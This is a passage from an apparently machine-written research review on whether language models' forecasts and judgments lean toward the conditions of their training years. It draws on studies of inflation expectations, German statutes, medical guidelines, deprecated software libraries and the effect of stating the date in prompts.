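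When studying people, Malmendier and Nagel replaced the date with the conditions of the time, and the same approach works here. The Federal Reserve's main interest rate was near zero at the end of 2014, above 2% at the end of 2018, near zero again at the end of 2021 and above 5% at the end of 2023. If the training era matters, the expectations of models with those cutoffs should rise and fall with the rates. If only the gap matters, they should drift steadily in one direction. But text collected by 2018 mostly describes earlier years, so the models' defaults may differ very little.

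A more decisive method would keep the cutoff fixed and change the mix of text. A researcher could train two models on text up to the end of 2024 and give one of them extra copies of text about years with high interest rates. The question date and its gap from the cutoff would also be the same for both models, so only the conditions described in the training text would differ. This is feasible for small models, as one pretraining run for DatedGPT took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

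### What researchers have run so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the clean test for a language model's beliefs about the present, though several studies have carried out parts of it. Stevanović changed the career history of the forecaster a model was playing, and *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changed the date attached to the same economic data. Neither study changed the training text.

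The closest design uses time-series models, which learn from past figures instead of text. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same histories of stock returns to versions of a model trained on data up to different years. For one of the five models tested, moving the training cutoff from the year before the forecast to the year of the forecast reversed the predicted direction of the US market in 27.9% of months.

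The training period can therefore change what a model concludes from the same evidence, though this figure probably overstates the effect. Each version came from its own training run, and even two runs on the same data would sometimes disagree. Monthly return forecasts also tend to be close to zero, so a small change can reverse their sign.

More surprisingly, training on data from after the forecast date usually made the forecasts worse. Among models trained on US data, the versions with later cutoffs had larger average errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns learned from later markets may fit earlier ones less well, which would be an effect of the training era. But the evidence is mixed, because when the models were trained on global data, later cutoffs typically improved forecasts for the US market slightly.

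*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) came closest to doing this with language models. The researchers gave ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models with different cutoffs only the name of a quarter, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether US GDP growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing would score 0.5.

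The ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall, although more than half of the quarters came after that cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general assumptions about dates and eras. If they are right, a date alone can affect a model's predictions about growth. But on the 53 quarters after its cutoff, this model scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.73, so its answers for those quarters may have been guesses.

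The same study contains most of the clean test. Four ChronoGPT models, with cutoffs in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024, read the same Federal Reserve statements and minutes from 2000 to 2026 and rated each one for inflation risk, among other things. Arunkumar and colleagues used the ratings to help forecast GDP and inflation. For GDP, their test could reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least roughly 9% to 13% of the forecast error, and every difference they found was smaller.

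None of their six main findings is about whether each model's ratings lean towards its training years. The researchers have released every rating, so others can check whether the 2011 model rated inflation risk lower in the statements of 2022 than the 2019 model did. They would have to exclude the 2024 model, because its training data covers the inflation that followed.

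## Whether economic forecasts carry the conditions of the training years

To look for anchoring without lookahead bias, researchers need a model whose training text ended shortly before conditions changed sharply. GPT-3.5 fits because its cutoff was September 2021. UK inflation had averaged 2.6% since 1989, but by February 2023 the official rate was 9.2%. If a model leans towards its training years, GPT-3.5's inflation forecasts for this period should show the effect.

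### A UK household survey answered by GPT-3.5

The Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Attitudes Survey asks people how much prices have changed over the past year and how much they expect them to change. For each of the 4,472 people in the February 2023 round, Anesti and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to pretend to be that person, described by age, sex, income, education, housing, social class and region. Each prompt also gave recent price rises of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, about 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The model picked its answer from a shuffled list of ranges that ended at "risen by more than 15%". In a second run, the prompts left out the price figures.

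The example prompt in the paper gives no date, so the price figures were the model's only sign that conditions had changed. The model also seems to have learned nothing about the surge in training. Anesti and colleagues asked it when Russia's military operation in Ukraine began, and it answered February 2014. It also declined to give UK inflation for February 2023.

They also had to choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They tried seven values on the previous survey round, from November 2022, and 1.5 matched the human answers best. This table gives average answers at that temperature for the February 2023 round:

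| Inflation over | GPT-3.5 without price data | GPT-3.5 with price data | Real households |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past year | 2.7% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| The next year | 3.5% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| A year, two years ahead | 3.5% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| A year, five years ahead | 3.3% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

The first row contains everything needed to work out a prior weight, the share of a judgment that comes from what the model already held. The default is 2.68%, the answer without price data. If the official 9.2% stands for what the evidence implied, then

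w = (9.2 − 9.39) / (9.2 − 2.68) = −0.03

which is zero for practical purposes. With a prior weight of 0.7, the model would have answered about 4.6%.

The official rate is not quite the right benchmark, because the model never saw it. Multiplying each price rise in the prompt by its share of the official basket gives

0.096 × 17 + 0.074 × 9.8 + 0.041 × 88 + 0.789 × 5 = 9.9%

The choice of benchmark and temperature changes the result somewhat, but the weight never gets far above zero:

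| Temperature | Default | Answer with price data | w if the evidence is 9.2% | w if the evidence is 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.68% | 9.39% | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 3.18% | 10.76% | −0.26 | −0.13 |

A negative weight means that the model overshot the evidence.

### How much the near-zero weight proves

The close match between 9.4% and 9.2% was partly luck. At a temperature of 0, GPT-3.5 always gives its most probable answer, and the average was 10.8%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the average largely because some simulated people reported falling prices, which makes no sense when food costs 17% more than a year ago. Few answers fell between 0% and 5%, the range typical of the training years, so the added randomness lowered the average, not a pull toward the inflation rates of that period.

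The model also weighted price categories poorly, though its total was reasonable. Anesti and colleagues calculated how much each price figure contributed to its answer at a temperature of 0. Food and restaurants accounted for just over half of the answer, but only about a quarter of actual inflation based on basket shares. The "everything else" category accounted for 15% instead of about 40%. People also pay too much attention to food prices, so the model may have learned this from human writing. The errors partly cancelled out, but they might not have with a different mix of price rises.

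The model also gave small changes in inflation less weight than large ones. When the researchers varied inflation in the "everything else" category and held the other figures at their long-run averages, the model's answer hardly moved between 0% and 2%, which is within the normal range. Above 2%, it rose about as much as the category's share of the basket would justify. A single prior weight cannot describe both responses, and a weight measured during an extreme surge may be a poor guide to how the model would handle a modest change.

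The biggest limitation is that the question asks about inflation over the past year, which is close to a weighted average of the figures in the prompt, so the model could get near the answer by combining them. Forecasting is much harder, and a belief about what is normal could affect the answer more. The result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 doesn't rely on an old figure when the prompt contains the data to estimate the new one.

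Anesti and colleagues could not repeat the result with another model. They tried six open models with suitable cutoffs, but these often gave several answers at once or picked options that weren't on the list. One of the six, the ChronoGPT chat model with a December 2021 cutoff, gave sensible figures without price data, but often just repeated fragments of the data when the prompt included it.

### Expectations for the years ahead

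GPT-3.5 overestimated inflation for the following year, whereas a model anchored to years of low inflation should forecast a quick return to normal from 9%. GPT-3.5 forecast 6.1%, households expected 5.1%, and the actual figure for February 2024 was 3.8%. Its five-year forecast was 5.4%, about 1.5 points above that of households and 2.1 points above its own forecast without price data. Nobody can check the five-year forecast until 2028, but the Bank of England's target is 2%, and the households' answers were already back within their historical range.

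Adding the price data raised the model's estimate of current inflation by 6.7 points, its one-year expectation by 2.6 points, and its two-year and five-year expectations by 2.1 points each. So 39% of the initial effect was left after one year and 31% after five. This pattern is also odd, because if a shock faded at a steady rate, with 39% surviving each year, less than 1% would be left after five years. The model answered more as if the surge had permanently raised normal inflation. A cruder effect could also explain the answers, such as the large numbers in the prompt pulling every answer upwards.

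Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, studied how models extrapolate when there is no real-world history to draw on. They generated artificial series with the formula

x(t) = μ + ρ · x(t−1) + ε(t)

where μ is a constant, here set to zero, and ε is a random shock. The persistence ρ determines how much of today's value carries over to the next period. At ρ = 0, each value is pure chance, and at ρ = 1 every shock lasts forever. The researchers showed six models a chart of 40 past values and asked for forecasts, then revealed the next value and asked again, for five rounds. They did this with 100 series for each of six values of ρ. From the forecasts they estimated the persistence that each model seemed to assume:

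forecast of x(t+s) = c + ρ̂ˢ · x(t) + error

The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reflected roughly the true persistence of each series. Smaller models from the same families overestimated persistence, especially for series with little of it, as people do in the same experiment. At five steps ahead, the large models overestimated it too. Telling the large models what kind of formula had produced the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

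Small errors in ρ have large effects at long horizons. If the true value is 0.4, about 1% of a shock remains after five steps, but a forecaster who assumes 0.8 expects 33% to remain. Overestimating ρ in this way would help explain why GPT-3.5 predicted that high inflation would last. It would not explain why the predictions levelled off between two and five years, since ashock would keep fading over that period.

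The bias works in the opposite direction from anchoring, since it gives the latest figures too much influence over long-range forecasts. But it doesn't rule anchoring out, because a random series has no counterpart in the training text and so gave the models no earlier typical level to return to. A model could extrapolate an unfamiliar chart too far and still expect interest rates to return to their level in its training years.

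These models are also old. Bini and colleagues chose them from those available when the study began in 2023 and shortly afterwards, and GPT-3.5 is older still. The study also gave models ten psychology questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect, the error of giving prior information too little weight. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for all ten. If one generation can make that much difference, results from 2023 are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 balance old and new information.

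### Higher answers from later releases

Comparing models trained on different periods could show whether the default follows the conditions of each period. Anesti and colleagues asked successive GPT releases the question about current inflation, without giving them price data. They used the same 200 simulated respondents each time, with nine orderings of the answer options. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released.

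Pretraining text may not fully explain the rise. The later models had read about the surge, but the rise also appeared among models that shared a stated cutoff of September 2021, whose pretraining text should not have mentioned it. Anesti and colleagues suggest that these models got the information in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters working in 2023 knew about the cost-of-living crisis, and some of that knowledge could have reached the model through their ratings. Models released in early 2023 did not show the rise.

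This is plausible, and it fits the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that the dates in post-training examples determine which year a model gives as the current one. But the only evidence is the timing, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data. Asking the later versions about events after September 2021, as Pęzik and colleagues did with other models, would be a more direct check.

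The size of the increase is another reason to doubt a simple pretraining effect. If a model's default were the plain average of all years since 1989, adding two years at 9% would raise it from 2.6% to only about 3.0%. An increase of 3 points a year requires the surge years to have far more weight than the others. That could happen if people wrote about the surge a great deal, or if developers concentrated recent material in post-training.

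At least two other causes are possible. The prompts gave no date, so a later model might have assumed it was 2022 or 2023 and answered correctly for that year. Its mistake would then be about the date, rather than a tendency to carry old conditions into the present. Later models may also have become better at imitating survey respondents, who tend to overestimate inflation.

Leakage and a training-era effect are largely compatible explanations of the default. If post-training gave these models the outlook of 2023, conditions at the time of training did shape their answers, but at a later stage than the formative-years account assumes. Anesti and colleagues point out that such a default also soon becomes outdated, because inflation fell quickly after the surge.

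None of this tests anchoring, because the comparison covered only answers given without price data. Running the later releases with the price data would have shown how much of the difference remained.

### Forecasters with invented careers

Stevanović varied the forecaster's history instead of the model's. One prompt had the model play an older economist who remembered the 1970s, another a younger one who did not, and a third gave no career. In the full design, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o answered each prompt five times with the data available in each of January, April, July and October 2021, which made 120 sets of monthly forecasts.

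The older economist's forecast for average inflation in 2021 was higher than the younger one's by 1.45 points with the January data and 1.70 points with the April data. Both models showed a similar gap in January, 1.56 points for Claude and 1.35 for ChatGPT. In their written explanations, the models treated 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation when answering as the older economist, but dismissed it as noise when answering as the younger one, because money growth had not led to inflation after 2008.

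By October the gap was down to 0.38 points. Stevanović takes this as support for Malmendier and Nagel's learning rule, in which people with shorter histories revise their views faster. But most of the October average was no longer a forecast. Nine of the twelve months had already happened, and both characters had the same figures for them. The models' forecasts for the other three months were:

| | Older economist | Younger economist | Gap | Actual inflation |
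|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 1.3 points | 11.5% |
| November 2021 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.6 points | 10.2% |
| December 2021 | 5.2% | 3.5% | 1.7 points | 8.3% |

The three gaps add up to 4.6 points, or 0.38 points when divided by twelve months. Over the months that the models still had to forecast, the gap averaged 1.5 points, slightly more than in January. Nine months of rising inflation moved both forecasts, but the younger economist had not caught up, so the biography had as much effect as before.

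This strong resistance to evidence comes from the role rather than the training window, which was the same for both characters. The older economist's prompt named the oil embargo, the stagflation of 1974 to 1980 and the disinflation that followed. A model can respond to those cues by writing what such a person would plausibly say.

Stevanović replies to this objection that the forecasts made without a biography fell between the other two at every date. He argues that if keywords were driving the results, those forecasts should have matched one of the characters' or varied erratically. That doesn't follow, because if one biography pushes forecasts up and the other pushes them down, a prompt with neither will land in the middle. He also cites the convergence over the year, which the October figures above put in doubt.

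Still, the experiment shows that the training text doesn't limit a model to one view of inflation. Researchers would need to compare models with different training windows to find out which view a model expresses when the prompt assigns no career, and how much that view depends on the mix of its training text.

### Simulated older people without the human pattern

If models understood in general how experience shapes expectations, stating a respondent's age might be enough for their answers to reflect it. Anesti and colleagues included age in every prompt but no life history. They then estimated how each older group's perceived inflation differed from that of people aged 16 to 24, holding income, housing, education and other characteristics constant. The table also gives official estimates of how the inflation each group actually faced differed from that faced by the youngest.

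| Age | Real respondents | GPT-3.5 (temperature 0) | Inflation actually faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | +1.5 points | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 35–44 | +2.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 45–54 | +4.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 55–64 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 65–75 | +4.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Real people in their late fifties and early sixties estimated inflation about 5 points higher than the youngest adults did, even though the prices they paid had risen slightly less. Anesti and colleagues consider this gap consistent with older people's memories of past inflation. The simulated respondents showed almost no such gap. Age differences in real people's expectations for the next year are weaker and less regular, and those among the simulated respondents were close to zero.

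Given only an age, GPT-3.5 didn't infer a lifetime of inflation and reason from it, whereas the models in Stevanović's study used the 1970s when a prompt mentioned them explicitly. This contrast suggests that the biography produced Stevanović's result. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, because Stevanović used newer models, a different country and professional forecasters instead of households. Giving the same model an age in one prompt and an age with a life history in another could settle the question.

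### Current models and household behaviour

The most recent evidence comes from *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), which tests 13 models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 32 prediction tasks built from six US household surveys. A typical prompt describes a household and its recent history, and the model predicts what the household will spend, earn or expect next. The prompt also includes growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates for the last four quarters, and their five-year averages. The example prompts name the month but not the year, so a model has to rely on the figures to recognize the period.

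Most models did better than a forecast of no change. The best, Fable 5.1, reduced the error on numerical questions by 12.2%. Huang and colleagues found no clear drop in accuracy after the models' cutoffs. They checked survey data released after mid-February 2026 and 454 answers released from July 2026, after Fable 5.1's June cutoff. They conclude that the models were not simply remembering published survey data.

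This result is only weak evidence against anchoring. Some of the surveys publish individual answers nine months or more after collecting them, so an answer released in July 2026 may describe a household in 2025. Conditions may also have changed too little in a few months to expose a bias towards the old ones.

Huang and colleagues also found that leading models predicted the most common outcome, usually the status quo, too often. In one task, the models predicted whether an unemployed person would be employed, unemployed or out of the labour force a month later. About half of these people were still unemployed, but Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted unemployment in 94% to 100% of cases. In five of the nine tasks with fixed categories, GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome every time.

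Much of this apparent bias against predicting change may come from the format, which required the models to name one outcome for each person. If someone has a 50% chance of staying unemployed and a smaller chance of either alternative, "unemployed" is the best single guess. A forecaster who could not tell these people apart would be right to give that answer for all of them, even knowing that half would not stay unemployed. Asking for probabilities would separate the effect of the format from a real bias against change.

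Even if the bias is real, it leans towards the household's current situation, which the prompt states, whereas anchoring to the training years would lean towards conditions that the prompt contradicts. The same models also predicted too much change in other tasks. When asked to predict the probabilities people would state for events such as high inflation, they underestimated how often people repeat their previous answer, which happened in 27% of responses in the baseline tasks, and no model did better than assuming no change. When asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate, three leading models predicted 30% to 40%, while the median household said 5%.

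## Outdated judgments in law, medicine and software

Laws, treatment guidelines and software libraries change on known dates and their old versions are on record, so researchers can tell an outdated answer from one that was never right. For example, until the end of 2024 a German tenant had to send a signed letter to object to a notice of termination, but since then an email has been enough. A model that treats an objection emailed in February 2025 as invalid is giving an answer that would have been correct a few weeks earlier. Inflation forecasts are hard to check for anchoring in this way, because nobody knows exactly what a careful forecaster would have predicted.

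### Three reasons for an outdated answer

The rule may have changed after the model's training text ended. If so, supplying the new rule should correct the answer.

A model's training data may include both the old and new versions of a law, medical guideline or software library, but much more text about the old one. If so, errors should be more common for recent changes, including some made well before the training cutoff.

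The model may instead have learned the newer rule and still apply the older one. To show this, researchers must first check that the model can state the newer rule, as Hossain and colleagues did with office-holders.

An outdated judgment is not evidence of anchoring to the training window if the model never saw the change. The other two causes are relevant to anchoring, but a fully anchored model would also keep its outdated judgment when the prompt contains the new rule.

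### German statutes before and after an amendment

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 312 questions based on six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 candidate questions from successive versions of the same provisions. Legal experts then rejected more than half, often because the change in the law didn't affect the answer.

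In 115 of the questions, the answer depends on a rule that took effect after November 1, 2024, which is later than the cutoffs of the two models tested on them. The other 197 describe older cases, to which the law of the time applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one was available. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August would have allowed it. The likely mistake here is to apply the newer law, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts.

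This table gives the share of answers with a fully correct legal outcome. Another model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's. All the tested models date from 2025. The older cases shown are the 113 that depend on a single provision, and the ranges cover results from two methods of finding the relevant law.

| Questions | Model | Unaided | With web search | With the law in force at the time |
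|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed after the cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Rule changed after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older case, older rule applies | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older case, older rule applies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Older case, older rule applies | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. On the recent amendments, GPT-5.1 scored only 40% unaided, and none of its legal reasoning was fully correct. It also never declined to answer, although its instructions were to do so when it lacked information.

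The most likely cause is that the models had never seen these amendments, though they may have read about some that parliament passed before the training cutoff. Both models reached the right outcome in at least 83% of cases when the prompt included the new text, even though they had presumably learned the old rule. The grader gave full marks for applying the right version in only 70% to 75% of cases. Some answers may therefore still have relied on the old rule, but failing to find the right provision would also have lowered the score.

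The older cases better test whether older text dominates, because the models had probably read both versions of the law. If older text dominated, these questions should have been easy. But the three models got half or fewer right unaided, and only 12% to 35% of their answers earned full marks for applying the right version. This suggests that the models lean towards current law, but the published scores don't separate answers based on current law from other errors. Claude Opus 4.5 also declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions.

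Web search was an unreliable remedy. Models using it scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of a law. The difference was small enough to be chance when models worked without search. A date filter, which extracted the date of the case from the question and passed on only provisions in force that day, worked better. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially.

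### Medical advice that later evidence overturned

The clearest medical example of a change made after a model's training involves hepatitis B. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM-Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization updated its hepatitis B treatment guidelines in 2024. The test used five cases for which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. GPT-4's advice agreed with the new guidelines 51% of the time without access to their text and 91% of the time with it.

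Most guideline changes are old enough for a model to have read both versions. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines updated between 2008 and 2026. Each question named the year of the updated guideline. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5, released in 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. It chose either of the two wrong options only 3% of the time, so its outdated answers were not random errors.

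Accuracy fell steadily as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which fits the argument that the volume of text sets a model's default. However, guidelines published after a model's cutoff cannot be in its training text. Since accuracy did not drop sharply there, part of every score must come from guesswork or from earlier research that supported the same recommendations.

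The models did even worse when the questions named the year of the older guideline instead, with accuracy only 25% to 54% of its previous level. Guan and colleagues also asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right point for just 3.6% of the guidelines, and its answers usually fluctuated with no clear pattern. It favoured the newer recommendation in every year for 12.7% of the guidelines and never consistently favoured the older one. All five models consistently favoured the newer recommendation for more guidelines than the older one, whereas a model anchored to old advice should do the reverse.

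*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 on 512 questions whose verdict had changed between versions of a Cochrane review. These reviews are regularly updated summaries of the medical evidence on a question. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update found that they may help. For each question, the models chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

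The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, which is weak evidence that they remember the old verdicts. Random guessing would give the outdated verdict about 33% of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated verdicts but only 31% of the latest ones, so a cautious model could seem outdated.

Five models were also tested on a larger, more informative set of 16,501 questions from the same reviews. Their average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues put the models' cutoffs in 2023, which is too late to explain a decline that began years before. They also searched the public training text of OLMo 2 and found that older reviews came up more often, which supports the text-volume explanation. However, the larger set includes superseded reviews with their original verdicts, so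 high scores for early years may partly reflect outdated knowledge.

A model can also give incomplete advice even when it is given the new guideline. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the revision in 98% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 92%, but fully applied the revision in only 78%.

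Omission probably explains more of the gap between 98% and 78% than resistance to new information does. Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues analysed most closely, failed to apply the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. It was less likely to apply a revision fully when the new recommendation was long. Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% but made no clear difference to how often it applied the whole revision. The prompt contained the old advice, so some of the outdated content may have come from there and not from training. The omissions still matter to patients, because two clinicians judged 61 of 144 incomplete answers to be clinically wrong.

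### Old functions and versions in generated code

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. When maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which warns programmers that a later version will remove it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, on 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. The models completed 28,125 pieces of real code from which the researchers had removed the old or new function. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models used a deprecated function 25% to 38% of the time.

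The rate of outdated completions differed significantly between code that had originally used the old function and code that had used the new one. Some of these completions may therefore have been good predictions. A program written in the style of 2018 probably runs on a 2018 version of the library, so a model that completes it with the old function may be using evidence about the date.

Models also choose old versions of whole libraries. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models solve 1,000 programming problems from Stack Overflow and list the version of each library they used. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. The 9- and 31-month figures both rely on cutoffs taken from the models' own answers, which are often wrong. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 with an official cutoff in August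 2025, the lag was about 16 months.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to there being more text about versions that have been around for years. This is plausible, since three-quarters of the choices for one popular library were the same version. But they measured the lag from release dates, and the latest version of a library that rarely changes may itself be more than a year old.

In 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, at least one of the chosen versions had a publicly known security flaw. Between 72% and 91% of those flaws had become public before the model's cutoff, so the models may have read about them and recommended the versions anyway. Wang and colleagues think the models can't connect a flaw to a version number. If that is right, this isn't a case of models knowing newer information and not using it.

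Telling the models to avoid unsafe versions lowered the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for some models the share rose. Naming a safe version for each library lowered GPT-5.4's share from 46% to 11%. The models therefore readily used a newer version number once the prompt supplied it. The problem is also smaller in ordinary use, because GPT-5.4 specified a version for only 6% of libraries when it wrote a standard list of required libraries, so the installation software can choose a recent version of the rest.

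A model that knows the version number may still choose the wrong function for it. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Accuracy was about the same across versions for functions that had never changed, but fell towards the newest versions for functions that had. The models' cutoffs did not explain the decline, though having less training text about newer versions would.

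Adding the required version to the prompt did not measurably improve accuracy. Adding a description of what the missing function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but this mainly clarifies the task and doesn't tell the model what has changed. Ashik and colleagues report success rates of 48% to 51% for leading models on *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), another test that specifies the version.

The models in LibEvoBench had no tools, whereas a coding agent can look up documentation. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks things up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. An agent therefore has no reason to check an old function that still runs.

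Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 software changes made after December 2023, describing each change in the prompt. The models were mostly small, and all were old by late 2026. With a short description, the models at least partly adopted 75% of the changes, and 43% of the resulting programs ran. With full documentation, 66% ran.

Use of outdated functions explains only some of these failures. Among the programs that did not adopt the change, 16% used the old function and 42% left out the required function. For 97 of the 270 changes, the models had no older version to use because the function was new.

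Models can also be wrong about AI, which changes quickly. Google's Gemini, for example, has treated newer AI models as fictional, but one case doesn't show how often models misjudge what current AI can do.

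## Whether stating the date changes forecasts and judgments

Telling a model the date is the easiest remedy to try for an outdated answer. In the medical tests, naming a year did not reliably get models to give that year's guideline, even though they had probably read it. In ordinary use, by contrast, today's date is always later than the text a model learned from, so the model has no stored answer for it.

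### From dated training text to dated prompts

Date conditioning began as a training method, when Dhingra and colleagues put the year in front of each training text. They compared the resulting model with nine separate models, one for each year from 2010 to 2018. The single dated model scored slightly higher on facts about people and organizations, with about a ninth of the nine models' combined parameters. After a short round of further training on a mixture of new and old text, it performed as well as a dated model trained from scratch for 30 times as many steps.

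*TiMoE* (2025) describes a stricter use of the date. Its model combines parts trained on text from different periods, and a date supplied with the question switches off every part trained on later text. The best versions were about 3% more accurate on dated questions than ordinary models of similar size, which were given the date only in the prompt.

Most developers rely on the prompt to supply the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined chat templates, the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model receives. Templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always the current one. In Meta's Llama 3 models, the date appears directly below a line giving the knowledge cutoff as December 2023. For closed models, the company's servers can add the date where users can't see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero,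 Bui and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, and the model could still identify the current date.

Some conversations, however, have no date. The IBM and Mistral templates insert one only if the developer has not written a system prompt, and the Llama 3.1 template does not use the system clock.

### The likely present when nobody states it

A model without a date still has to assume one. Suppose its developer releases it 9 months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following 24 months. The average moment of use is then

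9 + 24/2 = 21 months after the cutoff.

If a model's cutoff is the end of 2024 and people use it from October 2025 through September 2027, its best single guess at the year is 2026, which will be right for 12 of those 24 months. If it names its cutoff year instead, as OLMo 2 did after fine-tuning, it will be wrong for the whole period.

The figure depends on how long the model stays in use and on when most of that use happens:

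| Release after cutoff | Period of use | Pattern of use | Average moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 24 months | even | 21 months after cutoff |
| 9 months | 24 months | falls steadily to zero | 17 months |
| 9 months | 24 months | rises steadily from zero | 25 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | even | 15 months |
| 4 months | 24 months | even | 16 months |

Recent models reach users sooner after their training cutoff. If Claude Fable 5 were used evenly over its first year, the average use would come about ten months after its cutoff. Developers can't know a model's lifetime in advance, but all these estimates are better than assuming that no time has passed.

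The calculation also requires an accurate estimate of the model's own cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was nine months too early, so adding 21 months to it would give a date only 12 months after the true cutoff. The average is also only a starting point, and the model should adjust its estimate if a user mentions a recent product or election.

### Answers that change with any date

Interpreting an experiment that varies the stated date requires knowing how much a date changes answers that should not depend on it. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models exam questions, arithmetic, programming problems and writing instructions, and removed all randomness from the answers. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. Most of these changes cancelled out, so overall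 scores typically moved by about 2 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models, telling them it was each date in 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics. These gaps compare the extremes of a year of runs, so they exaggerate the usual effect. No date was consistently better. A given date moved the scores of two models in the same direction 51% of the time, about what would be expected by chance.

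This is noise unrelated to beliefs about the present, so asking for one forecast under each of two dates would prove very little. An experiment needs many answers per date and a difference in the same direction across models.

### The same economic figures under two dates

*Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, meets that standard. In each prompt, they told a model to ignore everything it knew from after a cutoff date, gave it "today's" date, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and the latest US growth and inflation figures, and asked it to forecast one of those three figures a year ahead.

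The figures came from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. For each quarter, Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the same figures presented as the news of February 2030. The instruction set the cutoff three years before the true date in both cases, so a model that followed it would have little reason to forecast differently under the two dates.

They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all open models from 2025. For every model and all three variables, the forecasts under the two dates differed by more than chance could explain. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic. These are sample answers from the paper:

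| Figures in the prompt | Forecast | Model | True date | "2030" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008: rate 1.0%, growth 0.8%, inflation 3.7% | Interest rate | Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| | | Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
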